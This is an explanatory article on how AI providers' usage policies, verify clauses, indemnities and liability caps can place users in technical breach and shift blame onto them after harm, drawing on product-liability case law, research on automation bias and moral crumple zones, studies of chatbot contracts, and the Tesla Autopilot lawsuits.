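# How AI usage policies can leave nearly every user in breach when harm occurs

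## How a broken usage rule becomes a defence

Companies that offer AI systems publish rules that ban some uses, such as making weapons or malware, and require some precautions, such as checking an answer before acting on it or keeping both hands on the wheel while a car steers itself. When an injured person or their family sues after an accident, the provider's lawyers search the record for a rule the user broke and argue that the user was at fault. OpenAI answered a wrongful-death suit partly by citing its terms of use, and the driver's duty to stay attentive came up repeatedly in the trials over Tesla's Autopilot. The argument is easiest to make when nearly everyone breaks the rules, because lawyers can then find a breach after almost any accident, including accidents that the breach did nothing to cause.

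The pattern is older than AI. In June 2011 Steven Iliades was running a 500-ton rubber-moulding press at a Michigan car-parts supplier when some parts fell to the floor inside it. His trainers had told him to switch the press to manual before reaching in, but he left it in automatic. He leaned in so far that he was behind the "light curtain", a row of beams that stops the press while something interrupts them. Since he no longer blocked the beams, the press closed on him, burning him and fracturing his back. He sued the manufacturer, Dieffenbacher, which pointed to the training he had ignored, and the trial judge dismissed the case.

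A usage policy is any document in which a provider tells users what they may and must do with an AI system, including terms of service, acceptable-use policies and instructions for use. A verify clause is a term that makes the user responsible for checking the system's output or supervising its actions. An output warning is a notice, shown with or near the output, that the output may be wrong. A technical breach is a violation of a rule's wording, whether or not it contributed to the harm. Iliades's breach did contribute, because in manual mode the press would have waited for an operator to restart it. With AI systems, it is often much harder to see whether a breach contributed to the harm.

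Usage policies are long. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, collected the policies of 30 developers as they stood in April 2024 and counted 127 distinct kinds of prohibited use. Anthropic's policy had 69, and OpenAI's and Cohere's had 46 each. Developers make these lists binding by writing them into the terms of service or the model's licence. An ordinary user will never do most of what the policies ban, but eight of the 30 explicitly prohibited medical advice, which is an ordinary thing to ask a chatbot for.

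### The legal routes from breach to blame

Suppose a builder asks a chatbot what load a timber beam can carry. The terms oblige him to have an engineer check such figures. He skips the check, the figure is wrong, and the beam comes down on him and on a passer-by. The provider can use the skipped check in several ways, and they move very different amounts of blame. (Most of the rules that follow come from the law of defective products, which grew up around presses, pipes and cars. A court has to accept that an AI system is a product, or at least reason by analogy, before it applies them.)

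A broken usage rule affects the misuse defence most. This defence argues that the harm came from using a product in a way its maker did not intend and could not reasonably foresee. Michigan defines misuse broadly in *MCL 600.2945*, which includes any use contrary to a warning or instruction from the maker, the seller or another person with the relevant knowledge or training. The builder's skipped check would seem to qualify. But under *MCL 600.2947*, a maker stays liable for misuse that was reasonably foreseeable, and most disputes are over whether it was.

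In *Iliades v Dieffenbacher North America Inc* (2018), the Michigan Supreme Court said a court must decide whether there was misuse, and then whether the maker knew or should have known of that particular misuse when it made the product. The user's carelessness does not settle the second question, though evidence that the misuse was common practice may. The justices sent the case back, and the Court of Appeals held that Iliades had misused the press and that his misuse was foreseeable. In a 2019 order, *Steven Iliades v. Dieffenbacher North America Inc*, the Supreme Court declined to review the case again, so Iliades's claim survived even though he had plainly breached the instructions.

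Justice Zahra dissented from that order and argued the manufacturers' side well. The evidence showed workers relying on the light curtain to pause the press while they took out finished parts, but not crawling in past it. One other operator had slipped behind the beams and set the press off, but he told nobody. Zahra argued that if a court can call even this misuse foreseeable, a maker has much less reason to build several layers of protection, since they will barely count in its favour. That argument has force for a maker whose safeguards a worker defeated one after another, but rather less for a provider whose only safeguard is a sentence in its terms.

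Dieffenbacher could not see inside a customer's factory, but a company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can keep a record of how people use it and release a new version every few weeks. If most users skip the check, it is hard to see how such a company could plead that it had no means of knowing.

Other states apply different tests. The commentary to the New Mexico Supreme Court's *UJI 13-1403 NMRA* (2025), a standard jury instruction, directs juries to the foreseeability of the risk rather than the user's culpability. By contrast, section 99B-4 of the North Carolina General Assembly's *Chapter 99B. Products Liability* bars a claim if the use that gave rise to it was contrary to "express and adequate" instructions or warnings that the user knew of or should have known of. The text makes no exception for foreseeable breaches and, unlike a neighbouring clause on the claimant's carelessness,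 does not require the breach to be a proximate cause of the injury. Breaking a rule that everybody breaks could still defeat a claim there, unless the court found the instruction inadequate. In practice, a claimant who thought nobody could follow the rule would have to argue that it was not "adequate".

Even where foreseeability is the test, the claimant can lose on the evidence. In California a plaintiff starts by producing evidence that the use was intended or reasonably foreseeable. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1205. Strict Liability* then puts the burden on the defendant to prove misuse so extraordinary that it counts as the sole cause of the harm. In *Bjoin v. J-M Manufacturing Company, Inc* (2025), on FindLaw, a jury found that a pipe layer's use of a power saw to cut asbestos-cement pipe in the 1980s met this test. His co-workers testified that people still did this,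 while the company's expert testified that the practice had essentially stopped by 1981. The appeal court upheld the verdict, largely because the pipe layer's lawyers had failed to set out the evidence against them, so the decision is weak authority on misuse itself. However, the pipe layer conceded that an adequate warning can preserve the misuse defence even when the misuse is foreseeable. On that view, an output warning could restore to an AI provider the defence that its own knowledge had taken away.

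*When Is Misuse Reasonably Foreseeable?*, a trade article for manufacturers in In Compliance Magazine, admits that how much misuse a maker has to anticipate is unclear until a judge and jury decide it after a trial. That uncertainty can help either side, and it gives a defendant reason to plead misuse even when the plea is weak.

If the misuse defence fails, the defendant can still argue comparative fault, the rule by which a court divides responsibility, and often damages, between the parties by percentage. If the builder's losses come to $1 million and the jury puts 30 per cent of the fault on him, he collects $700,000. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1207A. Strict Liability* (2024), the defendant must prove both that the claimant was negligent and that the negligence was a substantial factor in the harm. A technical breach should therefore not reduce the claimant's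 damages, but a jury that has heard about a string of broken rules may still count them in its percentage.

Some states bar recovery entirely once a claimant's share of the fault passes a threshold. Under the Florida Senate's *Comparative fault* (2026), a claimant who bears more than 50 per cent of the fault for his own harm recovers nothing, except in medical negligence cases. The builder would collect $550,000 if he were 45 per cent at fault, but nothing at 55 per cent. If his breach of the usage policy led the jury to add those ten points, the provider would save $550,000.

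Assumption of risk is an older doctrine with a similar aim. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts § 496A* (1965), a plaintiff who voluntarily takes on a risk arising from the defendant's carelessness cannot recover for the harm. An output warning helps to show that the user knew of the risk. The Institute has since rejected the separate defence, and the modern tendency is to treat it as part of comparative fault, which divides responsibility by percentage. But a model definition of fault, quoted in the opinion *Shephard assumption of risk*, includes misuse and the unreasonable taking of risks, with a causal link required for both, and leaves out "enforceable express consent". The percentages therefore do not apply to a person who has validly agreed in advance to bear a risk, and one would look for that agreement in a contract.

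Two other kinds of contract term can protect the provider. A limitation-of-liability clause caps what the provider owes its customer, perhaps at the fees the customer has paid, and doesn't depend on a breach by the user. An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses or legal claims. A usage policy may require the user to indemnify the provider, typically for claims that arise from the user's breach. How far either term is enforceable depends on its wording and on local law, especially for consumers.

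### The bystander

None of these contract terms binds the passer-by under the beam, because she never agreed to them. She also saw no warning and took on no risk. She can sue the provider in tort, the law of civil wrongs, which requires no agreement between the parties. A claim for breach of warranty would be weaker, since warranties come with a sale. North Carolina, for example, lets a buyer's family, guests and employees bring some warranty claims directly against the manufacturer, but not strangers in the street.

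The builder's breach can still reduce what she gets, for reasons unrelated to consent. In Florida a defendant may ask the jury to assign fault to someone who is not in the case, and each defendant then pays only its own percentage. If the jury puts 60 per cent on the absent builder and 40 per cent on the provider, the provider owes her $400,000 of a $1 million loss. She must pursue the builder for the rest, and he may have no money. As worded, the North Carolina bar is even harsher, because it depends on what "the user" knew and makes no exception for a claimant who is not the user.

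Ford tried this defence in a Michigan case. According to the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary*, a driver got out of a vehicle with the engine running and the transmission in drive, and it rolled into a pond, drowning two passengers. Ford argued that misuse barred the claims of the passengers' estates, although the summary describes no misuse by the passengers. The trial court treated misuse as a question of fact but ruled for Ford because the estates had not established a defect, and the appeal court agreed.

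An indemnity can then shift the provider's share to the user. After paying the passer-by $400,000, the provider may ask the builder to repay that amount under the indemnity. If the indemnity holds, the builder owes both shares, and the provider ends up paying nothing even though its figure was wrong.

### How often a breach turns up anyway

All of these routes start from the discovery that a user broke a rule, so it matters how surprising that discovery is. Suppose a policy has ten rules and each user has an 80 per cent chance of keeping each rule, independently of the others. About 11 per cent of users (0.8¹⁰) would keep all ten, and the other 89 per cent would break at least one. The table gives the same calculation for other values.

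| Share of users who keep each rule | 5 rules | 10 rules | 20 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 67% break at least one | 89% | 99% |
| 90% | 41% | 65% | 88% |
| 95% | 23% | 40% | 64% |
| 99% | 5% | 10% | 18% |

Assuming that users break each rule independently can overstate the share in breach, because careful people tend to be careful about everything. If the same 20 per cent of users broke every rule, only 20 per cent would be in breach. But repetition raises the share. A user keeps a ban on making malware without thinking about it, while a clause requiring users to verify answers applies every time they get one. Someone who checks 99 answers in 100 has a 63 per cent chance of having skipped at least one check after a hundred answers.

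Suppose that 89 per cent of harmless uses contain a breach and 95 per cent of harmful uses do. Dividing 0.95 by 0.89 gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.07, which measures how far a breach should shift the odds that a use was harmful. If one use in 1,000 ends in harm, learning that a particular use contained a breach raises its estimated chance of harm to about 1.07 in 1,000.

Finding a breach in the user's record is also weak evidence that a breach caused the accident. If a breach caused it, the record will certainly contain one. If something else caused it, and the user broke rules at the ordinary rate, the record will still contain one 89 per cent of the time. A breach is therefore only 1.12 times as likely to appear in the first case as in the second (1 ÷ 0.89), so finding one should barely change the view of anyone who was undecided.

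The rules may still be useful. On these same figures, the few users who followed all ten rules came to harm less than half as often as the rest. Perhaps the rules protected them, or perhaps cautious people follow rules and also avoid accidents for other reasons. Either way, that evidence comes from comparing the two groups, and a provider who only shows that one user broke a rule has not supplied it. It would help a court to know whether the accident would still have happened if the user had followed that particular rule.

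### Why people supervise reliable machines badly

The 80 per cent figure was invented, but there are good reasons to expect low compliance with clauses that require users to verify output. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough checking, and the related problem of complacency is monitoring a system less closely than it needs. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experiments in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and found that complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. Most people who use an AI system at work are in this position, since they adopted it to get on with something else.

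Having too little to do is also a problem. In *Attention and automation*, Young and Stanton propose that a person's capacity for attention shrinks to fit the demands of the task, so someone who only has to watch has less attention available when something goes wrong. They offer this as a theory of why too little work hurts performance, but it would explain why a supervisor with nothing else to do can still miss a failure.

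Greater reliability makes the problem worse, even leaving psychology aside. If a system errs once in 100 answers and each check takes five minutes, the user spends more than eight hours checking for every error found. If the error rate halves, that time doubles. As systems improve, users have less reason to obey the verify clause, but the clause stays the same.

Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" (1983) is the classic source for the worry that automation does not simply free people for higher judgement. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) draws on it and on later studies of pilots, in which awareness generally fell as automation increased and unused skills decayed. People must then take over at the worst moment, when they are least practised. Google's self-driving project concluded that it could not reasonably solve this "handoff problem" and stopped designing cars that relied on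 a handoff.

In Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation*, "misuse" means relying on automation too much, but in a Michigan court it includes using a product contrary to instructions. A user who trusts a chatbot's answer and skips the required check has done both, and psychologists' research on overreliance is some of the best evidence that the breach of instructions was foreseeable.

### The moral crumple zone

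The anthropologist Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a system they had little control over fails. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the reputation of the technology.

Elish's main examples come from nuclear power and aviation, not AI. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator tank, and operators relied on a wrong reading and shut off the emergency pumps. Headlines blamed human error. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot handed control to the pilots, one of whom pulled the nose up into a stall. The stall alarm stopped when the angle became too extreme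 for the computer to accept, and sounded again whenever a pilot began to correct it. All 228 people aboard died. News reports led with the pilots' confusion and mentioned only later that Airbus had already begun replacing those sensors. Elish found the same tendency to blame the nearest human after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018.

She also describes a case in which the press blamed the computer rather than the operators. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. By the time the accidents became public, investigators had spent months on the causes and had traced the fault to the manufacturer. The operators also had no way of knowing that the machine had malfunctioned unless patients reported pain. This suggests that quick publicity and a human who appears to be in control both help to form a crumple zone. A verify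 clause makes every user appear, in writing, to be in control.

Elish chose a handful of famous accidents and read the coverage of them, mostly in the American press. Her cases make the mechanism plausible but don't show how common it is, and she is explicit that her subject is the perception of blame, not legal liability. But perception can affect whether anyone is held liable, because people who believe an accident was their own fault may never call a lawyer. The broken rule then works as a defence before any court considers it.

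### Effect and intent

Under Elish's definition, the human may take the blame "accidentally or intentionally", and the two possibilities need different evidence. To show that usage policies shift blame onto users, one would need to know how often ordinary users break the rules and how courts, insurers and the public treat the breach afterwards. To show that providers write the rules for that purpose, one would need internal messages, drafting history, or a decision to keep a rule after learning that hardly anyone follows it, because high breach rates alone are not evidence of purpose.

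Long lists of rules can have innocent explanations. Klyman found that acceptable-use policies typically aim to prevent illegal or harmful content, and that developers also train their models to refuse the requests the policies forbid, which suggests the rules don't exist only for use in court. An open casebook on H2O explains that too many warnings numb or confuse readers, but that each one costs almost nothing to add, so leaving one out can look negligent after even a modest number of injuries. A cautious lawyer would therefore add another rule even with no wish to blame anyone.

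Other findings are less favourable to providers. Klyman found that developers alone decide what counts as acceptable use and rarely disclose how they enforce their policies, and that some use the policies to keep competitors out. A rule that a provider ignores for months and then invokes after an accident looks more like a defence than one it enforces every day. This is only suggestive, though, because Klyman also found the policies hard to enforce.

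Intent hardly matters for most of the legal routes. The Michigan test depends on what the maker knew or should have known, so a provider with the best motives fails it if its own records show that most users skip the check. This gives providers a reason not to measure compliance at all. The words "should have known" are meant to cover providers that don't measure it, but a claimant then has to prove, without internal records, what the provider chose not to count.

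## What chatbot contracts require of their users

Anyone who opens a chatbot account accepts a contract, usually without reading it. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort et al., 2026) examines these contracts from the position of a consumer in the European Union. It covers six services: Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Mistral's Le Chat and DeepSeek's chatbot. The researchers collected each service's terms as they stood on 6 November 2025, along with every linked document that formed part of the contract. There were 21 documents in total, seven of them for ChatGPT.

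Four annotators worked in pairs, with a different pair for each service, and answered 59 questions about each contract, such as who is liable if an output breaks the provider's rules. Even after practice rounds, the two members of a pair disagreed 86 times in all. In about two thirds of these cases, one reported something and the other reported nothing. Copilot's terms accounted for 24 of the disagreements and Le Chat's, which fit into one document, for only two. An annotator with experience of legal terms then settled each difference with the pair, help that ordinary users don't have.

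The six contracts barely differed on the main points. All of them made users solely responsible for keeping inputs and outputs within the provider's rules, and liable if a third party complained. No provider accepted liability for outputs or promised any level of accuracy. The providers listed what users must not do but not what the service was suitable for, and they gave no guidance on how users could control the model's outputs. Users could lose their accounts for a breach, but no provider explained which breaches would bring suspension and which would end the contract.

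Mistral's terms forbid the "customer" from reporting a "serious incident" to an authority unless AI law requires the report. Pandit and colleagues found nothing in the terms that distinguishes business customers from individuals for this rule.

An earlier comparison of 13 providers by Edwards and colleagues, *Private Ordering, Generative AI and the "Platformisation Paradigm"* (2025), reached a similar result. According to Pandit and colleagues, it found that providers assigned the risks of copyright infringement, privacy breaches and illegal content unconditionally to the user. Edwards and colleagues suggested that providers were casting themselves as neutral intermediaries, like a website that hosts what other people post. The analogy is a poor fit because a chatbot's provider built the model that wrote the answer, whereas a video site does not make the videos its users upload. Klyman's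 survey of acceptable-use policies counted what providers ban, and these two studies add that users are also held responsible for what the model does.

### Duties that users cannot perform

Pandit and colleagues argue that users cannot carry out some of these duties. An output depends on the user's prompt, but also on the model and on the "system prompt", a set of instructions that the provider adds to the conversation. When an output breaks a rule, nobody can be certain whether the user's prompt or the model caused it. The user can only reword the prompt and hope the next output complies. Five of the six providers also explicitly ban reverse engineering, so a user who probed the model to find the cause would break another rule.

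The argument is stronger for some duties than for others. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply to individuals outside Europe, make users responsible for "Content", which includes the model's output, and require them to ensure that it violates no law. On a literal reading, a user could be in breach as soon as the model gives an unlawful answer. Copyright raises almost the same problem, because someone who asks for a picture of a castle cannot see the model's training images and so has little chance of knowing whether the result copies an illustrator's work.

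But users do control what they do with an answer. A builder who asks a chatbot what load a beam can carry cannot make the figure right, but he can wait for an engineer to check it before using it. Users can therefore usually meet the duty to ensure accuracy, though it takes so much work that many will skip it.

Pandit and colleagues read contracts and did not observe users, so they did not study how many people skip it. They also left out advertising and on-screen notices, both of which affect what a user can reasonably be expected to know. Anthropic, Mistral and OpenAI all changed some of their terms or policies soon after the study ended, though a preliminary look at the new versions suggested that several of the main problems remained.

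### Verify clauses at four providers

OpenAI requires individual users to evaluate whether output is accurate and appropriate for their use case before they use or share it, with human review "as appropriate". Its business terms make the customer solely responsible for the same evaluation. In the Copilot terms that took effect on 24 October 2025, Microsoft (2025) tells users to check Copilot's output before they make decisions or act.

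Anthropic warns in its consumer terms that an answer may seem accurate because it is detailed and specific, and still be wrong. According to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, Anthropic adds that users should not rely on any output without independently confirming it. ConductAtlas also quotes a clause requiring users of NotebookLM, Google's research and note-taking tool, to carefully evaluate all output before relying on it. Contracts for programmers are similar. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) reports that GitHub makes users fully responsible for the code its assistant suggests.

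These clauses can require a lot of checking or very little. On a strict reading, a person who gets ten answers a day and checks each for five minutes would spend about 300 hours a year doing so. On a looser reading, a glance is enough for a recipe or a birthday poem, and only important answers need real checking. OpenAI's wording allows both readings because the evaluation it requires depends on how the user intends to use the answer.

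The vagueness matters most after an accident. Until then, users will naturally take the looser reading. Afterwards, the provider's lawyer can argue that a proper evaluation would have caught the error, so the user must not have evaluated the answer properly. On that argument, anyone who is harmed by relying on a wrong answer has broken the verify clause. The builder has a good reply if he can produce an email from his engineer approving the figure. His reply is much weaker if he read the answer twice and thought it sounded right, even though that is probably more than most people do.

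### Extra rules for high-stakes uses

OpenAI bans users from using output about a person in any way that could affect that person legally or materially, such as in credit, education, employment, housing, insurance or medical decisions. The ban has no exception for output that a human has checked. A manager might use a personal ChatGPT account to summarise a job applicant's CV, check the summary line by line against the original, correct it, and then use it to decide whether to offer an interview. She would still appear to be in breach, even though she had done everything the verify clause could require.

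Anthropic's *Usage Policy* instead attaches conditions, under the category "High-risk Use Case Requirements". According to ConductAtlas, the requirements in the version that took effect on 12 November 2026 include review by a qualified human and disclosure that AI is involved. Anthropic explained in a 2025 update that these requirements apply when the model's outputs reach consumers, not in dealings between businesses. A company can plan for such a rule by hiring reviewers and adding a notice, but that doesn't ensure the reviewers read what they approve.

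Google tells NotebookLM users not to rely on the tool for medical or legal matters, according to a clause quoted by ConductAtlas, and Microsoft tells Copilot users not to rely on it for important advice. Neither company can expect people to follow these rules perfectly, because people do not always know in advance which advice will be important.

Other rules are easy to break without noticing. OpenAI prohibits users from sharing their login details and from representing output as human-written when it was not. On a strict reading, someone who signs a thank-you letter that ChatGPT wrote might break the second rule. Microsoft allows Copilot only for "your own personal use", so using the consumer version to draft a work email is arguably a breach. A Hacker News commenter quoted a clause from Anthropic's European consumer terms that rules out "any commercial or business purposes". If the quotation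 is right, the clause seems inconsistent with the name of Claude Pro, a plan covered by the European version of Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025).

These last rules have nothing to do with whether an answer is right. If the builder lets his brother use his account, the beam is no more likely to fail, but sharing the login still breaches the contract, and a lawyer can cite it along with the other breaches.

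### Copilot and "entertainment purposes"

The October 2025 terms also included the sentence "Copilot is for entertainment purposes only." After users noticed it, Microsoft confirmed that the wording needed an update, according to ITPro's *That language is no longer reflective of how Copilot is used today*. In a statement to PCMag, reprinted by Windows Central, a spokesperson called it "legacy language" from Copilot's launch as a search companion in Bing and said Microsoft would change it in the next update.

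Microsoft describes the product very differently elsewhere. In a note on Copilot for individuals dated 10 November 2026, Microsoft (2026) lists research, file analysis and shopping among the common uses, along with a feature that drafts and sends email and schedules meetings. It also "encourages" users to review all content before acting on it, a milder wording than the instruction in the terms.

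The difference would matter if someone relied on Copilot's research and was harmed. Microsoft would have trouble claiming misuse, because it lists research among Copilot's uses. Even under North Carolina's harsher rule on ignored instructions, the claimant could argue that an instruction is not "adequate" if the maker's own guide contradicts it.

The "entertainment purposes only" sentence could still matter in a dispute over comparative fault. Microsoft's lawyers could cite it, along with the plainer warning beside it that Copilot can make mistakes, to argue that the user knew the risk and was careless to take it. The claimant would answer that a reasonable person reads such a phrase on a research tool as boilerplate.

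### Who pays when somebody else sues

Every Copilot user promises to cover Microsoft's losses and legal fees from outsiders' claims relating to that person's use of Copilot, even if the user has broken no rule. OpenAI asks for an indemnity only from businesses and organisations.

If the beam fell on a passer-by and a court ordered the provider to pay her $400,000, Microsoft's terms would make the user owe the company the whole sum, provided a court enforced the clause. Under OpenAI's indemnity clause, he would owe nothing if he was repairing his own house, but if he was working as a builder, OpenAI could argue that he was a business and owed the full amount.

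When a user suffers a loss, OpenAI limits its total liability to $100 or the amount the user paid in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. Someone paying $20 a month could therefore recover at most $240 for a million-dollar loss, even if they had followed every rule. With such a cap, a provider has little need to show that the user broke a rule unless the cap is unenforceable, and OpenAI acknowledges in the same terms that some states and countries restrict such limits.

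Under its *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, OpenAI indemnifies business customers of its API, the interface through which developers build its models into their own products. The indemnity covers claims that a customer's use of an output infringes someone's intellectual property. OpenAI's terms for individuals contain no such promise.

The first exception to the cover depends on what the customer or the customer's end users "knew or should have known". A company could lose its protection because of something one of its users should have realised, perhaps in a conversation that nobody at the company saw. The company therefore has another duty of supervision, and failing at it could cost as much as a copyright judgment.

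Exceptions of this kind can be fair or unfair depending on how closely they relate to the claim. Suppose a provider withdraws its cover if the customer switches off a filter designed to block copied text. The customer can comply by leaving one setting alone, and both sides can check afterwards whether it did. Switching the filter off also makes copying more likely, so the breach is plausibly connected to the harm.

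If a provider's cover against copyright claims lapsed after any breach of its usage policy, a customer that forgot to tell its users they were talking to an AI would lose that cover, even though telling them would not have prevented the copying. A clause that ended cover only when the breach contributed to the infringement would protect the provider against careless customers nearly as well.

Customers also have to notice when their coverage changes. *Microsoft Product Terms Update* (2026), by the licensing consultancy SAMexpert, reported that Microsoft dropped a copyright designation for Copilot Studio, its tool for building AI agents, from its June terms without announcing the change.

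### The providers' reasons

Strict terms have legitimate uses. A provider needs to be able to remove people who use a chatbot to harass someone or write malware, and a published rule gives it a reason to cite when a user appeals. Anthropic's Safeguards Team monitors use to enforce its policy, and OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* describe content moderation by automated systems and human reviewers.

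This is a good defence of the bans on harmful use, but it does little to justify the verify clause, since requiring users to check output for accuracy doesn't help catch malware authors. Providers also don't need a breach to close an account. Microsoft reserves the right to cut off Copilot users at its sole discretion and without notice, unless the law forbids it, and OpenAI can suspend anyone whose use could cause risk or harm.

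Other laws give providers a reason to impose the high-stakes rules. Many countries already regulate decisions about people in credit, housing, insurance and employment, so a provider that let its chatbot make such decisions freely could get into trouble with regulators. An insurer pricing the provider's liability cover would presumably favor the ban too, because it reduces the provider's legal risk.

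The best argument for the verify clause is that the user knows what is at stake, which the provider often does not. The same figure for a timber beam might be used in a school essay or to build a roof. The provider cannot have an engineer check every answer, but the user can easily tell which answers need that check, so it seems reasonable to ask the user to verify some of them. It is less clear that the user should bear the whole loss when the provider's figure was wrong and the user's only fault was believing it.

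Pandit and colleagues see only two explanations for the blanket disclaimers. Either the services cannot achieve good quality, or the providers want to avoid responsibilities that European law would otherwise give them. Another possible explanation is that a service can be very good on average while its provider remains unable to promise that any particular answer is correct. That would justify refusing to guarantee every answer, but not refusing to publish an error rate, and the annotators found no quality measure of any kind in the six contracts.

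Selective enforcement also has an innocent explanation. A provider would lose most of its customers if it closed the account of everyone who failed to check an answer. It would also struggle to identify them, because a chat log does not show whether the builder called an engineer, although it might show whether he opened the pages the chatbot cited. It therefore makes sense to focus enforcement on dangerous users.

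OpenAI's terms also provide that failure to enforce a provision does not waive the right to enforce it later. Such clauses are routine in commercial contracts and harmless in most of them. But when nearly everybody breaks a rule, the clause means that years of non-enforcement give users no protection under the contract.

### Whether any document shows intent

None of these documents shows that a provider wanted its users to be in breach. They are contracts, policies, product guides and a press statement, and include no internal messages or drafting history. Pandit and colleagues infer a motive from the contracts' wording and cite no internal document.

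The similarity of the contracts is weak evidence too, because Edwards and colleagues found that companies increasingly base their terms on one another's. They also worried about a "de facto cartel" that imposes the clauses most favourable to a few powerful companies. But a lawyer who copies a competitor's verification clause may never have thought about how many users will comply with it.

The entertainment line in Copilot's terms is the most suspicious item. Microsoft called it a leftover, but wrote in its summary of changes for the October 2025 terms that it had rewritten and reorganised them to be clearer and simpler. Whoever rewrote them either missed the sentence or decided to keep it. Carelessness explains this at least as well as strategy, and a company that planned to use the sentence in court would have been unwise to tell a reporter it was a leftover.

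Anthropic explained that its high-risk requirements did not apply between businesses, which meant that many customers were not bound by a rule they might otherwise have been breaking. This is some evidence that the company was not trying to keep its customers in breach.

### When a term fails in court

Some of these terms may be unenforceable. OpenAI applies its liability limits only "to the maximum extent permitted by applicable law", which leaves users to work out what the law allows. Pandit and colleagues argue that several of the terms they read are potentially unfair under European consumer law.

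A ruling of that kind would matter a great deal for the terms about money. If the court refuses to enforce the cap, the user's maximum recovery rises from $240 to whatever the court thinks the loss was worth. If it refuses to enforce Microsoft's indemnity, Microsoft has to bear its own share of the passer-by's claim.

The verify clause would lose much less force, because it can also count as a warning. Michigan's definition of misuse covers ignored warnings, whether or not the user agreed to a contract. Even if the clause fails as a contract term, the provider can still argue that the user ignored a warning and ask a jury to assign the user a share of the fault.

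For the clause to count as a warning, though, the provider would need to show that the user saw it or should have seen it, and a sentence in one of seven linked documents is not a convincing warning. Providers seem to understand this. Microsoft reminds people in Copilot's interface, as well as in its documents, that the system can make mistakes.

Users may find it hard to get a ruling. OpenAI sends most disputes with individual users to arbitration unless they opt out within 30 days of opening the account, and it prohibits class actions. A user who wants to show that practically everyone skips the check, and that OpenAI should have foreseen it, would probably have to gather the evidence for a single claim. Few lawyers would take a claim that may recover at most $240.

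## Driver supervision rules in the Tesla and Uber crash cases

The lawsuits over Tesla's Autopilot contain much better evidence of how people treat a supervision rule than a chat log could, because a car can record whether its driver has a hand on the wheel, while a chatbot's provider can seldom tell whether a user checked an answer. Autopilot steers the car within its lane and controls its speed and its distance from the vehicle ahead. It is at Level 2 on the car industry's automation scale, which runs from 0 to 5, so the driver must watch the road the whole time and is responsible for whatever the car does.

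### What Tesla required and what the car checked

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) describes the rules for drivers of a 2019 Model S. In it, Judge Beth Bloom ruled on which claims in *Benavides v. Tesla* could go to trial. In the owner's manual, a file on the car's touchscreen, Tesla told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel at all times, watch the road and be ready to act immediately. It also told them to use Autosteer, its steering feature, only on highways and limited-access roads, and never on city streets or where there might be pedestrians or cyclists. Before using Autosteer for the first time, a driver had to enable the feature while parked. After that, each time the driver engaged it, the car displayed a reminder to keep hands on the wheel and be ready to act.

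The car checked that the driver's hands were on the wheel by measuring the turning force on it. If he ignored the audible warnings, he got a "strikeout", and Autopilot stayed off until he shifted into park and back into drive, which could take a few seconds. *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, a law professor's post on Marquette Law School's blog, describes how owners shared tricks for fooling the sensor, such as wedging an orange or a water bottle in the wheel.

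Drivers who didn't cheat also adapted to the reminders. In 2024 the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reported that volunteers who drove a Tesla for several weeks learned when the reminders came and responded quickly enough to stop them escalating, but still did other things behind the wheel. Such reminders train people to respond to them, and drivers can respond without looking at the road for long.

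Enforcing the rule about roads did not require a sensor in the cabin. Software can use a car's location to block Autosteer on roads where the rule forbids it, a restriction known as geofencing. Alan Moore, an expert for the plaintiffs in *Benavides*, wrote that Tesla had the technology to do this in 2019, including on the road where the crash happened. Tesla still let drivers use Autopilot on two-lane county roads. Away from highways, it limited the cruise control to 45 miles per hour, but a driver could exceed the limit by pressing the accelerator.

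After a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot order product changes, recommended that six carmakers confine systems like Autopilot to the conditions they were built for and find better ways to sense whether drivers were engaged. Tesla did not respond. It later argued that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, had rejected the recommendations.

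NHTSA's investigation concluded that Autopilot's controls "did not sufficiently ensure driver attention and appropriate use", while the system's apparent competence and ease of use encouraged drivers to trust it. The agency found crashes in which the driver reacted late or not at all across every version of the hardware and in all kinds of circumstances, which makes them hard to blame on a few unusually reckless people. NHTSA also called the name "Autopilot" misleading and noted that other carmakers used more modest words, such as "assist".

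In December 2023 Tesla responded by recalling about two million cars in the United States for a software update that added reminders and suspended Autosteer for drivers who kept ignoring them. The update still did not confine Autosteer to the roads named in the manual. NHTSA then opened another investigation into whether the update was adequate, pointing to 20 crashes in cars that had received it. Those crashes show that the problem had not gone away, but without the number of miles the cars had driven, they don't show whether the update reduced crashes.

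### Two wins in California

Tesla won the first two Autopilot cases that reached a jury. In one, Justine Hsu was using Autopilot on a city street near Los Angeles in 2019 when her Model S swerved into a kerb and the airbag broke her jaw. She asked for more than $3 million. Tesla argued that its manual warned against using Autopilot on city streets and that she had been careless.

In April 2023 the Los Angeles jury found that neither Autopilot nor the airbag had failed to perform safely and that Tesla had not intentionally withheld facts from the plaintiff. It awarded her nothing. Jurors told Reuters that Tesla had clearly warned drivers that the car did not drive itself, and that they blamed the driver's distraction.

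Those remarks suggest that the warnings did more than support a finding of carelessness. When a court asks whether a product performed as safely as its users would expect, a maker that tells users to expect little lowers that standard. The supervision rule can then defeat the claim before the jury divides the blame by percentage.

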